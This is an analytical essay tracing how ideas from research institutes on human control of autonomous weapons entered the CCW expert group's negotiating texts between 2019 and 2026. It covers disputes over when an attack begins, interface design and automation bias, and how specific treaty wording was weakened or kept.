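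SIPRI cited the same German paper for both answers to the second question, which suggests that some governments had not yet settled on a view.

The GGE's 2019 guiding principles did not resolve the dispute over software, because governments on both sides could agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons.

### One duty, two readings

The clearest disagreement was over one sentence of the 1977 Additional Protocol, under which attackers have to call off or interrupt an attack "if it becomes apparent" that they are aiming at a civilian target or would cause excessive harm to civilians. The Non-Aligned Movement and the nine states inferred that someone must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it, because otherwise neither problem could become apparent to anyone and the duty would have no effect.

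Other governments replied that the law requires only precautions that are feasible at the time. If it demanded constant supervision, every missile that nobody can recall after launch might be unlawful, even though states have used such missiles for decades. They added that in air defence a machine may be better able than a person to take precautions, because it reacts faster.

The objection about missiles is strong for a weapon that flies for a minute towards a target somebody chose, but weaker for one that searches for six hours, because a great deal could become apparent in that time to someone watching. The text of the duty does not mention flight time, though, so a government that wants long searches supervised would do better to propose a new rule than to rely on that text.

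### When does the attack begin?

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, so a user has to know when an attack starts. SIPRI found that neither the GGE nor legal scholars had discussed this in detail for autonomous weapons. For example, if someone activates a munition at 8:00, and it starts searching when it reaches its area at 10:00 and selects a vehicle at 10:40, it may be unclear at which of these times the attack started.

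| Start of the attack | Time | What the commander would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 8:00 | Every strike the munition might carry out, at least two hours ahead |
| Beginning of the search | 10:00 | The same strikes, but with information that is still good at 10:00 |
| Selection of a target | 10:40 | The strike on this vehicle, of which the commander may know nothing |

An early starting point at least ensures that a person has to make the legal judgement. A late one ties that judgement to a particular vehicle, which looks protective, but if nobody is supervising the munition at 10:40, no person can make the judgement, and a government might argue that software may do so instead.

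SIPRI used the CCW's protocol on mines to offer an argument for treating activation as an attack. The protocol treats placing a mine indiscriminately as indiscriminate use, and switching on an autonomous weapon is probably the closest equivalent to placing a mine. SIPRI allowed for a possible exception when the weapon begins to search only later. The United States had taken a different view in 2019, writing that the mere activation of a weapon system "might not constitute an 'attack' at all".

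It also matters when an attack ends, because a new attack would presumably require a fresh legal assessment, while resuming a suspended one might not. SIPRI thought it might be difficult to tell the two apart if the user sends the munition a new target profile in flight.

The same disagreements affect the legal reviews that states conduct before they adopt a weapon. A reviewer who thinks software is allowed to apply the law would test whether the weapon can distinguish a soldier from a civilian. One who thinks only people are allowed to do so would examine whether the weapon's features help or hinder its user in telling them apart. Two governments could therefore review identical weapons in good faith and reach opposite results. States have not agreed on standards for these reviews, and few are known to conduct them regularly.

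SIPRI's report shows that a promise to use autonomous weapons "in compliance with IHL" commits governments to less than it seems, because each can interpret the law in its own way. The report's weakness is that it ends mostly in questions, and a government that opposes new rules can use a long list of unresolved legal issues as a reason to keep talking. SIPRI itself recommended deeper discussion and suggested using scenarios to find out which combinations of human and machine tasks states would reject.

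UNIDIR had just tried something similar in regional table-top exercises held between September 2020 and June 2021. Participants discussed attacks with different degrees of autonomy in various scenarios. According to UNIDIR's *Table Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), the exercises were meant to build a shared understanding of how people and machines should interact during an attack.

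### What an operator has to see and understand

Supervision also depends on the equipment used for it. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Puscas examined the screens, buttons and software that connect an operator to a weapon. She interviewed eight specialists and drew heavily on research about cars and aircraft. An interface supports human control mainly by letting the operator monitor the weapon and override it or switch it off.

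To do this well, an operator needs what psychologists call situation awareness, which has three levels. At the lowest level, an air defence crew perceives basic facts, such as the position and type of nearby aircraft. At the next, it understands what those facts mean, for example that an aircraft threatens the ship. At the highest, it can project what will happen next and decide what to do. A crew can have all the facts on a display and still not understand them or be able to project what will happen.

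The operator also has to understand the weapon. According to Puscas, a good interface should let the operator observe the weapon's status, predict its behaviour and direct what it does. An abort button gives the operator only some ability to direct the weapon, and it is of little use if the operator cannot tell that the weapon is about to make a mistake.

The United States had long required interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and the GGE listed such interfaces among possible safeguards in 2019. Puscas warned that designers could mistake this for a demand for simple interfaces, which may only hide the complexity of the system behind them. She thought operators should form an accurate picture of how the weapon works, including its limits, before they use it. Weapons that keep learning make this harder, because the system that operators trained with may have changed by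 the time they use it in combat.

### Failures of attention and trust

The ICRC had already warned in 2019 that supervision was not a complete solution. Puscas explained that better equipment may not solve its problems, because people cannot watch a screen for hours and remain ready to intervene. One of her interviewees described command centres where nothing happens for a long time and then something happens suddenly. The expert said it is hard to make sense of the situation at that point, "no matter how good the interface is".

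The more a machine does, and the better it does it, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a failure and take over in time. Researchers call this the automation conundrum. SIPRI and the ICRC had recognized that one measure can partly make up for the lack of another, but here improving reliability weakens supervision, which complicates any rule that requires both a highly reliable weapon and an alert supervisor.

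In the Patriot accidents of 2003, the operators formally had control, but they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, the displays were confusing and sometimes wrong, and the training was inadequate. One of Puscas's experts used the phrase "fully autonomous by neglect" for a weapon that its crew cannot effectively override.

SIPRI and the ICRC had cited the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of under-trust. Puscas cited it as an example of over-trust, because the crew failed to challenge the system's identification of the aircraft. She also blamed a display that made the airliner seem to be descending towards the ship. The crew may have trusted some of the data too much and other data too little. The accident does not support a general instruction to trust machines less. Operators have to know which outputs to doubt, and a warning in a manual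 is not enough to teach them that.

Puscas described several remedies. Designers could give operators meaningful tasks, such as searching for particular objects, instead of asking them to wait for a failure. Systems could prompt operators for help when uncertainty is high. Armed forces could introduce autonomous functions gradually, so that crews learn how to return to manual control. None of these would fully solve the problem, since errors increase during long periods of supervision even among people selected and trained for the work.

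Much of this evidence concerns ordinary automation, as Puscas acknowledged, because researchers have studied it for much longer than autonomous weapons. That is a limitation, but probably not a serious one for her findings on attention, which depend on how people behave. There is little reason to expect a tired operator to be more alert when using a more capable machine.

### Can the machine explain itself?

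Puscas was cautious about using interfaces to show why the software chose a target. Most tools for explaining machine learning made sense mainly to specialists. An explanation can overload an operator who has only seconds, or convince one who should check further. Many tools also explain a decision only afterwards, which helps with investigations and training but not with stopping the attack.

She gave the example of a screen that shows an 87 per cent probability that something is a legitimate target. If the figure is accurate, about 13 of every 100 things given this score will not be legitimate targets. The operator still does not know whether 87 per cent is enough, and IHL sets no minimum percentage. The figure may also be inaccurate in unfamiliar surroundings, for the reasons UNIDIR gave in *Known Unknowns*.

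If a machine's explanations were perfect, people might blame the operator alone for mistakes, including those that began with the designers or planners. Tools for explaining software have developed since 2022, and better tools would make this concern more pressing.

### "Widely considered"

Puscas wrote that the three types of control that SIPRI and the ICRC had proposed were "now widely considered to impose practical limits" on autonomous weapons. She noted that a similar classification appeared in the GGE chair's summary for 2020. SIPRI's 2021 study had cited the same summary as evidence that states received the proposal well.

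Puscas's statement is good evidence that specialists around the GGE had come to sort the measures in the same way by 2022. It does not show that governments had accepted the three types as obligations. People can agree that a limit on the search area is practical without agreeing that it is mandatory. Both studies relied on a text by the chair, who listed the three kinds of constraint as a subject for further work and recorded a concern that requiring weapons to be capable of deactivation might go beyond what states required of weapons already deployed.

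A UNIDIR paper asked the GGE to say more clearly what it expected of human control, so that engineers would know what to design for. UNIDIR presented the paper to delegates at a side event, *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

### From questions to proposals, 2023–2026

By 2023 the GGE had many national proposals to consider, and UNIDIR compared those submitted up to the end of 2022 under eleven themes. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) looks beyond weapons to uses such as training, cybersecurity and information operations, and finds familiar problems with biased data, unpredictable results and opaque software.

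The ICRC's 2025 paper on autonomous weapons, which has the same title as SIPRI's study, answered several questions that SIPRI had left open, including when an attack begins and whether instructions given in advance can fulfil the duty to cancel an unlawful attack. The paper gave delegates a complete position to accept or dispute. It did not bind governments that read the law differently, but they now had to explain where they thought the ICRC was wrong.

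For the GGE's final session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the ICRC (2026) wrote a working paper on the draft elements. It considered them a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027 and argued for keeping them all. It also wanted to add two rules from its 2021 position, a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and a requirement that other autonomous weapons attack only military objectives by nature. Both rules limit what a weapon may attack, so they would still offer some protection when the operator is inattentive or the link has failed.

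## Which ideas reached the negotiating texts, 2018–2026

In August 2026 the ICRC wanted to add two rules to a long draft, much of which resembled what the institutes had been writing since 2014. The GGE's texts show when each idea entered the negotiations, in what words, and how much of it governments were willing to keep.

The main texts are these:

- the eleven guiding principles of 2019, which the CCW's parties endorsed;
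- the reports that the GGE adopted in 2022 and 2023;
- the rolling text of 18 December 2025, a working draft by the GGE's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch;
- the draft report that he circulated on 7 July 2026;
- the final report, which the GGE adopted in September 2026.

The two drafts have a weaker status than the others. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems records only provisional agreement, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Even the final report is a set of "elements of an instrument", which would bind nobody until states put them into such an instrument.

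The official date of adoption is 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. The Chair had stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past midnight on the day its mandate expires. The transcripts of the final week are unofficial and come from speech-recognition software, so individual words may be wrong.

| Idea | Early source | Rolling text, December 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
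|---|---|---|---|
| Critical functions | ICRC, 2014 | Box I, paragraph 1: the weapon can "identify, select, and engage a target" | Kept, and based on what a weapon is capable of doing |
| Control across the life cycle | US directive, 2012; CNAS, 2015 | Box IV, paragraph 3 | Kept in part, without references to design and development |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | UNIDIR, 2014 | Box III, paragraph 7B and 7E | Probably kept in general terms, without "military objectives by nature" |
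| Supervision and deactivation | ICRAC, 2014 | Box III, paragraph 7D, on deactivation only | Deactivation probably kept |
| Predictability | UNIDIR, 2014 | Box III, paragraph 2: effects that users can anticipate and limit | Anticipated effects kept, the word "predictability" dropped |
| The word "control" | Article 36, 2013 | Box III, paragraph 6: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

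### Critical functions

No text the GGE agreed up to 2023 defined an autonomous weapon. In 2023 the group noted only that any characterization would have to allow for future technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Box I of the December 2025 text took the functional approach that the ICRC had proposed in 2014. It covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator".

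The ICRC had counted two critical functions, selecting and attacking, and had treated identification as part of selection. A definition that lists identification separately and joins the three verbs with "and" may require a weapon to do all three. Suppose a reconnaissance drone identifies some vehicles as hostile and a munition then chooses one and strikes it. The munition is autonomous under the ICRC's definition, but its owner could argue that it is not autonomous under the three-verb definition because it did not identify anything.

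The GGE spent much of its September 2025 session on such questions. The Chair had written a background paper on critical functions and "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). He circulated a revised Box I on 3 September and further suggestions the next day. On Friday, 5 September, delegations discussed the ICRC's draft wording on the critical functions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, and the Chair issued additional thoughts. The ICRC has no part in the CCW's decisions, but by then it was helping to draft the definition.

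The December text still had three verbs, but it closed some of the gaps. It describes a "functionally integrated combination" of components, so the drone and the munition might count as one weapon system if they work together. It also provides that a weapon can meet the characterization even if a human sets the parameters of its targets. Without that clause, governments could have excluded almost any weapon, since somebody always programs the target profile. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the characterization workable and urged delegations not to narrow it.

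At the final session, delegations argued about attacks in which people have already chosen the target. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to adding a reference to the moment of engagement because it thought that who determined the target mattered more than exactly when the weapon struck.

Hours before the adoption, the Chair read out the GGE's understanding of the clause, now paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have determined, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category within which the weapon finds its own targets. A weapon that searches within a category remains autonomous.

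This distinction roughly settles the cases that Amoroso and Tamburrini discussed in 2019. The characterization excludes missiles that divide up a line of tanks the crew has identified, but includes a missile that searches an area for tanks.

The Chair also explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterization, and that the GGE had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A capability test would cover the armed supply convoy in UNIDIR's example if its gun can find and engage targets by itself.

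A test of capability also seems to include Phalanx and Goalkeeper, the naval guns whose owners had long resisted a broad definition. These governments could still seek exemptions, since the December text reserved the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Türkiye also noted on 4 September that paragraph 25 was without prejudice to future understandings. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal commentary from EJIL: Talk!, raises the question in its subtitle of whether this was "Consensus Without Agreement". The suspicion is reasonable, since governments could accept a broad characterization without settling which of the covered weapons any rules would apply to.

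### Control across the life cycle

The idea of a weapon's life cycle entered agreed texts early and easily, but at first only in connection with responsibility. Guiding principle (b) of 2019 requires states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons and to consider this "across the entire life cycle". Principle (c) adds that human–machine interaction may take place at various stages, but neither principle requires control at any stage.

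The 2022 conclusions of the GGE on LAWS barely addressed the duties of people other than the one who fires. Paragraph 19 of its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) obliges "Humans responsible for the planning and conducting of attacks" to comply with IHL. By including planners, the GGE acknowledged that they have duties too, as Ekelhof had argued about NATO's targeting process. But planners already had these duties, so the sentence added nothing to the law.

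In 2023 the GGE agreed that states must comply with IHL throughout a weapon's life cycle. The December 2025 text went further and called for human judgement and control "across the lifecycle". It also listed several familiar measures:

- legal reviews, including new reviews after significant changes to the weapon;
- tests with realistic simulations of the places where people will use it;
- training and instructions for operators and the chain of command;
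- steps against bias in data and against operators' tendency to trust a machine too much.

Box III contained two stricter provisions. Paragraph 8 required people to take the rules into account in "design, development, and use", so it applied to engineers as well as commanders. Paragraph 4 required states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures.

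On 3 September 2026, the Chair removed the whole paragraph banning the making and acquiring of such weapons and left the subject for possible future negotiations. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the decision.

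Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text also lacked references to design and development. The Chair, presenting that text a week later, still described a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle. The two accounts are compatible, since the text can keep tests, reviews and training without including any rule for designers. But iPRAW's "control by design" has lost much of its support in the text, since a government can test a poorly designed interface and train its crews to cope with it instead of redesigning it.

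Some governments also used the life cycle to argue against a stricter rule on individual attacks. At the final session, the British delegate warned that if the GGE focused on responsibility at one point in the life cycle, it might overlook other forms of governance and control. The ICRC and Article 36 had worried about this use of the idea in 2019.

### Limits on targets, duration, area and scale

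Governments submitted ten working papers in 2022, including a draft protocol, but the GGE's report that year contained no practical limit on autonomous weapons. It listed options ranging from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. In 2023 the GGE agreed on limits to the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the scale of operations. These are almost exactly the four headings the ICRC had used in May 2021.

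Under the 2023 agreement, states were to impose the limits only "where necessary", as quoted in Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*. Article 36 considered the limits the only significant content in the report. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* was harsher, arguing that this discretion might even weaken existing legal requirements. That seems overstated, because a government must impose any limit it needs to comply with IHL, whether or not a GGE report calls that limit necessary. Still, a government that saw no need for a limit could do nothing and remain within the text.

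The December 2025 text no longer contained that condition. Under paragraph 7B, states should ensure that those responsible for an autonomous weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The limits now had a stated purpose, much like the control measures in the SIPRI–ICRC report, but they were still weaker than obligations because the paragraph used the word "should".

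The number of engagements was a useful addition because limits on area and time alone do not distinguish one munition from forty. It was no longer in the draft by the final session. In a United Nations (2026) transcript, the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and others in asking the Chair to restore it, and responded to the view that "scale" already covered the number of engagements. "Scale" can include that number, but a commander could also take it to mean only the size of the area.

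The restriction on targets was a greater loss. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC complained that the July draft omitted the limit to targets that are military objectives by nature, which earlier versions of the rolling text had included. To illustrate the risk, it described a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes.

The ICRC cited the rolling texts of May and December 2025 as sources for the lost rule. But the December version is weaker. It says states should keep autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and restrict their use to "military objects", without the words "by nature". A government could call a bus carrying soldiers a military object, so this version would have added little to the existing duty to attack only military objectives. The rule had therefore lost most of its force by December at the latest,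 and the July draft removed the rest.

Governments also disagreed about the status of the remaining measures. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. The ICRC replied, in effect, that the measures were a minimum and that a user must be able to impose a limit even if a particular attack does not call for it. Canada held that the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together, so a state could choose among them according to the circumstances.

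On the ICRC's reading, the munition that searches for radars must have some means of limiting the area and time in which it operates, and must also meet the other requirements, but on Canada's reading a narrow target profile might be enough by itself. The text set no maximum area or time, which the ICRC itself pointed out to reassure governments that the measures were not too demanding. The 2020 SIPRI–ICRC report had not set one either.

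On 3 September the Chair described the paragraph on measures as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. The limits therefore had an advantage, since every government had already accepted them once. No earlier agreed text contained the restriction to military objectives by nature.

### Supervision and deactivation

In 2019 the ICRC described supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate as absolute minimum requirements. Neither appears in that year's guiding principles or in the GGE's 2022 conclusions. The December 2025 text included deactivation but no duty to supervise.

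Under paragraph 7D, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms. The "and/or" allows a government to build in such a mechanism instead of giving the operator an off switch. The CCW's protocol on mines offers a similar choice, and the December text used the protocol's terms self-destruction, self-neutralization and self-deactivation.

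CAPTOR, the American seabed mine, fails the ICRC's minimum, but a version that disabled itself after a fixed period could satisfy paragraph 7D. This may be a sensible result for a weapon under water, where civilians are rare. It is less reassuring for a loitering munition over a town, because a munition set to destroy itself after two hours could still hit a bus that arrives after ten minutes.

The December text called for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Both provisions would help a human supervisor if there was one. Both subjects appear in Puscas's 2022 study for UNIDIR, and the GGE had listed interfaces in 2019.

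At the final session, delegations considered stronger wording, apparently from Ireland, under which people would "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which it thought contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence against an incoming threat, where an operator may have only seconds and no realistic chance to intervene.

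Air defence is a good example against requiring continued human supervision of every weapon, and CNAS had used it to make the same argument in 2015, but it has little bearing on slower weapons. A rule could require continued supervision except for weapons that defend against missiles or other fast attacks, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini had proposed. The GGE's drafts did not separate weapons in this way, so the example of air defence helped shape the wording for all of them.

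The ICRC did not defend constant control either. It told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC was describing existing law and still wanted a future treaty to include supervision. But governments that opposed such a treaty could accept this description of the law without agreeing to anything more.

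### Predictability

In 2023, Stop Killer Robots criticized the GGE for omitting predictability, understandability, explainability, reliability and traceability from its report. "Predictability" is not in the December 2025 text either, but Box III, paragraph 2 contains a closely related rule. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances.

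By July 2026, the draft included the previously missing terms. The ICRC described paragraph 39(c) as requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how an autonomous weapon operates. On 2 September, Mexico welcomed the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability, as recorded in the United Nations transcript *6th Meeting* (2026). A day later, the Chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms of international humanitarian law or share an interpretation of them. He tried to keep the paragraph by explaining what each concept required. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text omitted all of the terms, so they had been in the drafts for less than nine months.

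The rule on effects fared better. Türkiye mentioned it, as paragraph 32 of the July draft, among the paragraphs that remained on the last evening. The Chair later told the parties that the adopted elements require people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances.

The GGE kept a version of what the ICRC in 2019 called broad predictability, which concerns the results of using a weapon. This fits existing law, because commanders already have to foresee the effects of their attacks. The GGE dropped the terms that would have set standards for the machine itself.

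The difference may seem small to a commander, because she needs a reasonably predictable weapon to anticipate its effects. It matters more to engineers and officials who buy weapons. If the functions for identifying and selecting targets must be adequately reliable, these engineers and officials have something to test and possibly reject before any commander is involved. A rule about effects in the circumstances of use leaves more to the person who launches the weapon.

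The loss of traceability, one of the three conditions SIPRI set out in 2021, affects investigations after an incident. The December text required states to have internal mechanisms for these investigations, but it did not require anyone to keep the records they depend on.

The GGE also dealt with weapons that change during use. The December text would have states ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". UNIDIR had described this problem in 2017, and the ICRC had proposed in 2021 to prohibit weapons that change their own targeting criteria. The December measure was milder than a prohibition, and "significantly" was open to interpretation. On 3 September the Chair switched to "material" as the standard term because he thought "substantially" was ambiguous.

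### From "responsibility" to "control and human judgment"

The 2019 guiding principles refer to responsibility and use the word "control" only in the phrase "responsible chain of human command and control", which describes ordinary military organization. The GGE's report that year also described human judgement as essential for compliance with the law. The 2022 conclusions did not mention human control over weapons.

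In 2023 the GGE recognized that control was needed. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this but criticized the report for not explaining what control required. The rolling text partly addressed this. In the December 2025 version, paragraph 6 of Box III reads in part, "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", and is followed by five measures, including a responsible chain of command, limits on use and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

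The phrase was a compromise between the American side of the debate, which had long preferred "judgement", and Article 36's side, which had long preferred "control". "Context-appropriate" let the amount of both depend on circumstances, as "appropriate levels" had in the 2012 American directive. Nobody had managed to bring back "meaningful". The UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a side event on 1 September with "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

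The first of the five measures was more specific than the phrase itself, calling for an "assessment of legal obligations by a human". SIPRI had found in 2021 that governments disagreed on whether software could be allowed to make these assessments, and this wording assigned them to people. However, the measure used only "should" and did not specify when the person had to make the assessment.

At the final session the Chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change. It had objected that readers might take the original phrase as a single concept requiring human control of the weapon throughout its operation. The United Kingdom also preferred the new order and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that make an attack lawful. Greece and Panama preferred the original but could accept the change, and Greece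 pointed out that the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada also accepted the change, provided that this explanation stayed in the text.

The word order matters because "human" naturally describes both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only the second in "control and human judgment". Under the latter wording, a software limit on the search area could count as the control and an officer's decision at launch as the judgment. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. The explanatory sentence, which allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", partly met this concern, though Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become remote and procedural.

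A rule of this kind still requires somebody to make the decision and set the limit, but it is much closer to the American position of 2012 than to what Article 36 asked for in 2013. The noun "control" reached the agreed text after the United States had resisted the term for years. In return, supporters of the term accepted a version that does not clearly require a person to control the weapon after launch.

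### The last night

The July draft's central provision was paragraph 36, which required human judgement and control and added four measures, (a) to (d). The ICRC had asked delegations to preserve the measures' level of detail. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye still referred to paragraph 36(d) as the rule on mission parameters, so at least that measure had stayed in the text through the week. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, the Chair later told the parties that the adopted elements specified how people exercise control and human judgement and included "relevant measures".

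Neither the Chair nor Human Rights Watch went through the measures one by one. The numbering also changed during the week, because the Chair deleted one paragraph and split one measure in two, so Türkiye's 36(d) may not be the 36(d) of July. The limits and deactivation probably remained in some form, since Human Rights Watch does not list them among the losses, but its account does not establish their final wording.

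In December, the measure on the chain of command included the phrase "due regard for ethical considerations", a small remnant of the long debates about dignity and death by algorithm. The adopted text no longer mentioned ethical considerations. The December text also lacked a ban on targeting people, the ICRC's main ethical demand, and the ICRC tried unsuccessfully to insert one in August.

According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and one change narrowed the scope from international law as a whole to IHL. The Chair described the scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase suggested by Britain that could cover slightly more than IHL. In most cases, either wording would leave little place in the text for the law on policing, under which officers may kill only as a last resort.

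The United States had said on 3 September that it wanted the text to state existing legal principles accurately and to clearly mark anything else. This test favoured ideas that could be expressed as duties under IHL, such as anticipating effects and taking precautions, over ideas from engineering and ethics, for which drafters had no treaty language to copy.

Türkiye then tried to limit how the remaining wording could be interpreted. In a statement for the record on 4 September, it said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye took "must" in the text to describe obligations that a particular state already had. It also read the rule on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions within limits a human had authorized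 beforehand.

Türkiye's statement does not bind other governments, and Austria or Brazil could read the same words differently. But Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding, which in a consensus forum is a warning about the next negotiation. At the preparatory meeting, Russia was willing to call human control an important element but held that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. If that view prevails, governments will all accept the word "control" but each will apply it in its own way, as UNIDIR's critics had feared when the institute suggested leaving the term undefined.

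### Two more years

The GGE recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

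On 21 November 2026, after a five-day conference, the parties reached a compromise. According to A News, the GGE has two years to develop an instrument and is to recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC pointed to an October vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, where 163 states backed a resolution calling for an instrument to be negotiated.

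Whether any idea in the elements becomes binding depends on their legal form, which is still undecided. A limit on duration and area, for example, could become an obligation for states that ratify a protocol, but it would be advice in a political declaration. The governments that accepted the wording in September did not know which form it would take, and any of them can still withhold consensus when the GGE makes its recommendation.

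## How far the studies caused the wording

When wording in a GGE text matches an earlier study, the drafters may have taken it from the study or from the study's own sources, which sometimes included governments. Resemblance is therefore weak evidence of influence. A citation in a government's working paper is stronger evidence, because someone in that delegation must at least have known of the study. Testimony from a participant that negotiators used a study is stronger still, although participants may say this out of politeness or to make their own text look well founded.

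The definition of an autonomous weapon shows how a text's similarity to a study can give a misleading impression of the study's influence. The rolling text of 26 July 2024 described a weapon that "can select and engage a target without further intervention by a human operator". Article 36 welcomed this in *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as broadly in line with the scope that the ICRC had proposed. The words, however, come almost unchanged from the American directive of 2012. *Locating LAWS* (Williams, 2021) calls the American wording one of the standard definitions. The ICRC wrote of weapons that "attack" targets "without human intervention", so a drafter could have written the 2024 sentence without reading an ICRC report. The ICRC's influence is easier to see in the term "critical functions", which the Chair put in the titles of two documents in 2025.

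Similar wording is even weaker evidence of a study's influence once states have agreed on a phrase, because drafters then copy it from their own earlier texts. The GGE wrote in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and used the same words in its draft of December 2025. The search for outside influence should therefore concentrate on the first appearance of an idea.

### What governments acknowledged

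In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) declared in writing, on behalf of 42 of the CCW's 128 parties, that the rolling text had "benefitted from the engagement and expert insights of the ICRC and non-governmental organisations". This is testimony that outsiders helped, but the signatories named no study or passage. The word "engagement" suggests that they were thinking at least as much of outsiders' work during the talks as of their publications. It is also unclear whether they meant to include UNIDIR, which is part of the United Nations, not an NGO.

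The 42 governments had a reason to praise the text, since they wanted to negotiate an instrument based on it. They included Sweden, Switzerland and Germany, which had paid for several of the studies, but not the United States or Russia, which later insisted on changes.

Some delegates asked for the ICRC's wording directly. In an unofficial United Nations transcript, a delegate, apparently Colombia's, supported the ICRC's text "because that specifies exactly what this concept actually means". This statement and the discussion of the ICRC's draft language in September 2025 are good evidence that negotiators worked with ICRC wording. However, the ICRC had written that wording for the talks, and its studies contributed at most indirectly. The link to a study is sometimes explicit, as when the ICRC (2026), in its working paper for the final session, referred delegates to particular pages of its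 December 2025 legal paper.

Brazil came close to citing iPRAW in 2019, when it used the panel's terms. The American paper of 2018 on human–machine interaction cites no outside institute, but that shows little about what its drafters had read. Working papers state national positions, so a diplomat who learned a distinction at a UNIDIR briefing need not footnote it. Governments do name outside experts when they find it useful. A Brazilian paper in Reaching Critical Will's list of 2025 documents discusses a robotics standard from the IEEE, an association of engineers. Brazil thought the standard could help build confidence between states.

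The studies also cited governments. Boulanin and colleagues listed American, British and Australian working papers among the existing proposals on human control, alongside the work of Ekelhof, Lewis, iPRAW and Article 36. They also took up the GGE's 2019 request for clarity on the "type and degree" of human–machine interaction that states should require. UNIDIR built part of its 2017 primer around five governments' definitions. Its *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) compiled governments' submissions, including papers from China and Russia. When a GGE text resembles one of these publications, the resemblance may therefore come from what governments had already written.

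### Money, workshops and careers

The institutes were in much closer contact with governments than the citations suggest. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, the German Foreign Office funded iPRAW to bring a researcher's perspective to the discussion. The three governments that had paid for the SIPRI–ICRC report also paid for SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

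| Studies | Who paid for the project |
|---|---|
| UNIDIR's papers and events, 2014 | Netherlands, Switzerland |
| CNAS's papers, 2015 | MacArthur Foundation |
| UNIDIR's primer, 2017 | Germany |
| iPRAW's reports | Germany |
| Ekelhof's research on targeting | Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs |
| SIPRI–ICRC report, 2020, and SIPRI's studies of 2021 and 2025 | Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland |

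The Netherlands appears in three of the six rows, and a Dutch ambassador later wrote the rolling text. A government that pays for a study is likely to read it, so the ambassador's team very probably knew the SIPRI–ICRC report. The team could have borrowed wording from it, but the Chair could keep only what delegations would accept.

Two GGE chairs attended expert workshops around the time they were in office. Amandeep Singh Gill of India joined the ICRC's round table on civilian robots in June 2018. Boulanin and colleagues thanked Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, who chaired the GGE in 2019, as one of 29 speakers and participants at the Stockholm workshop that June.

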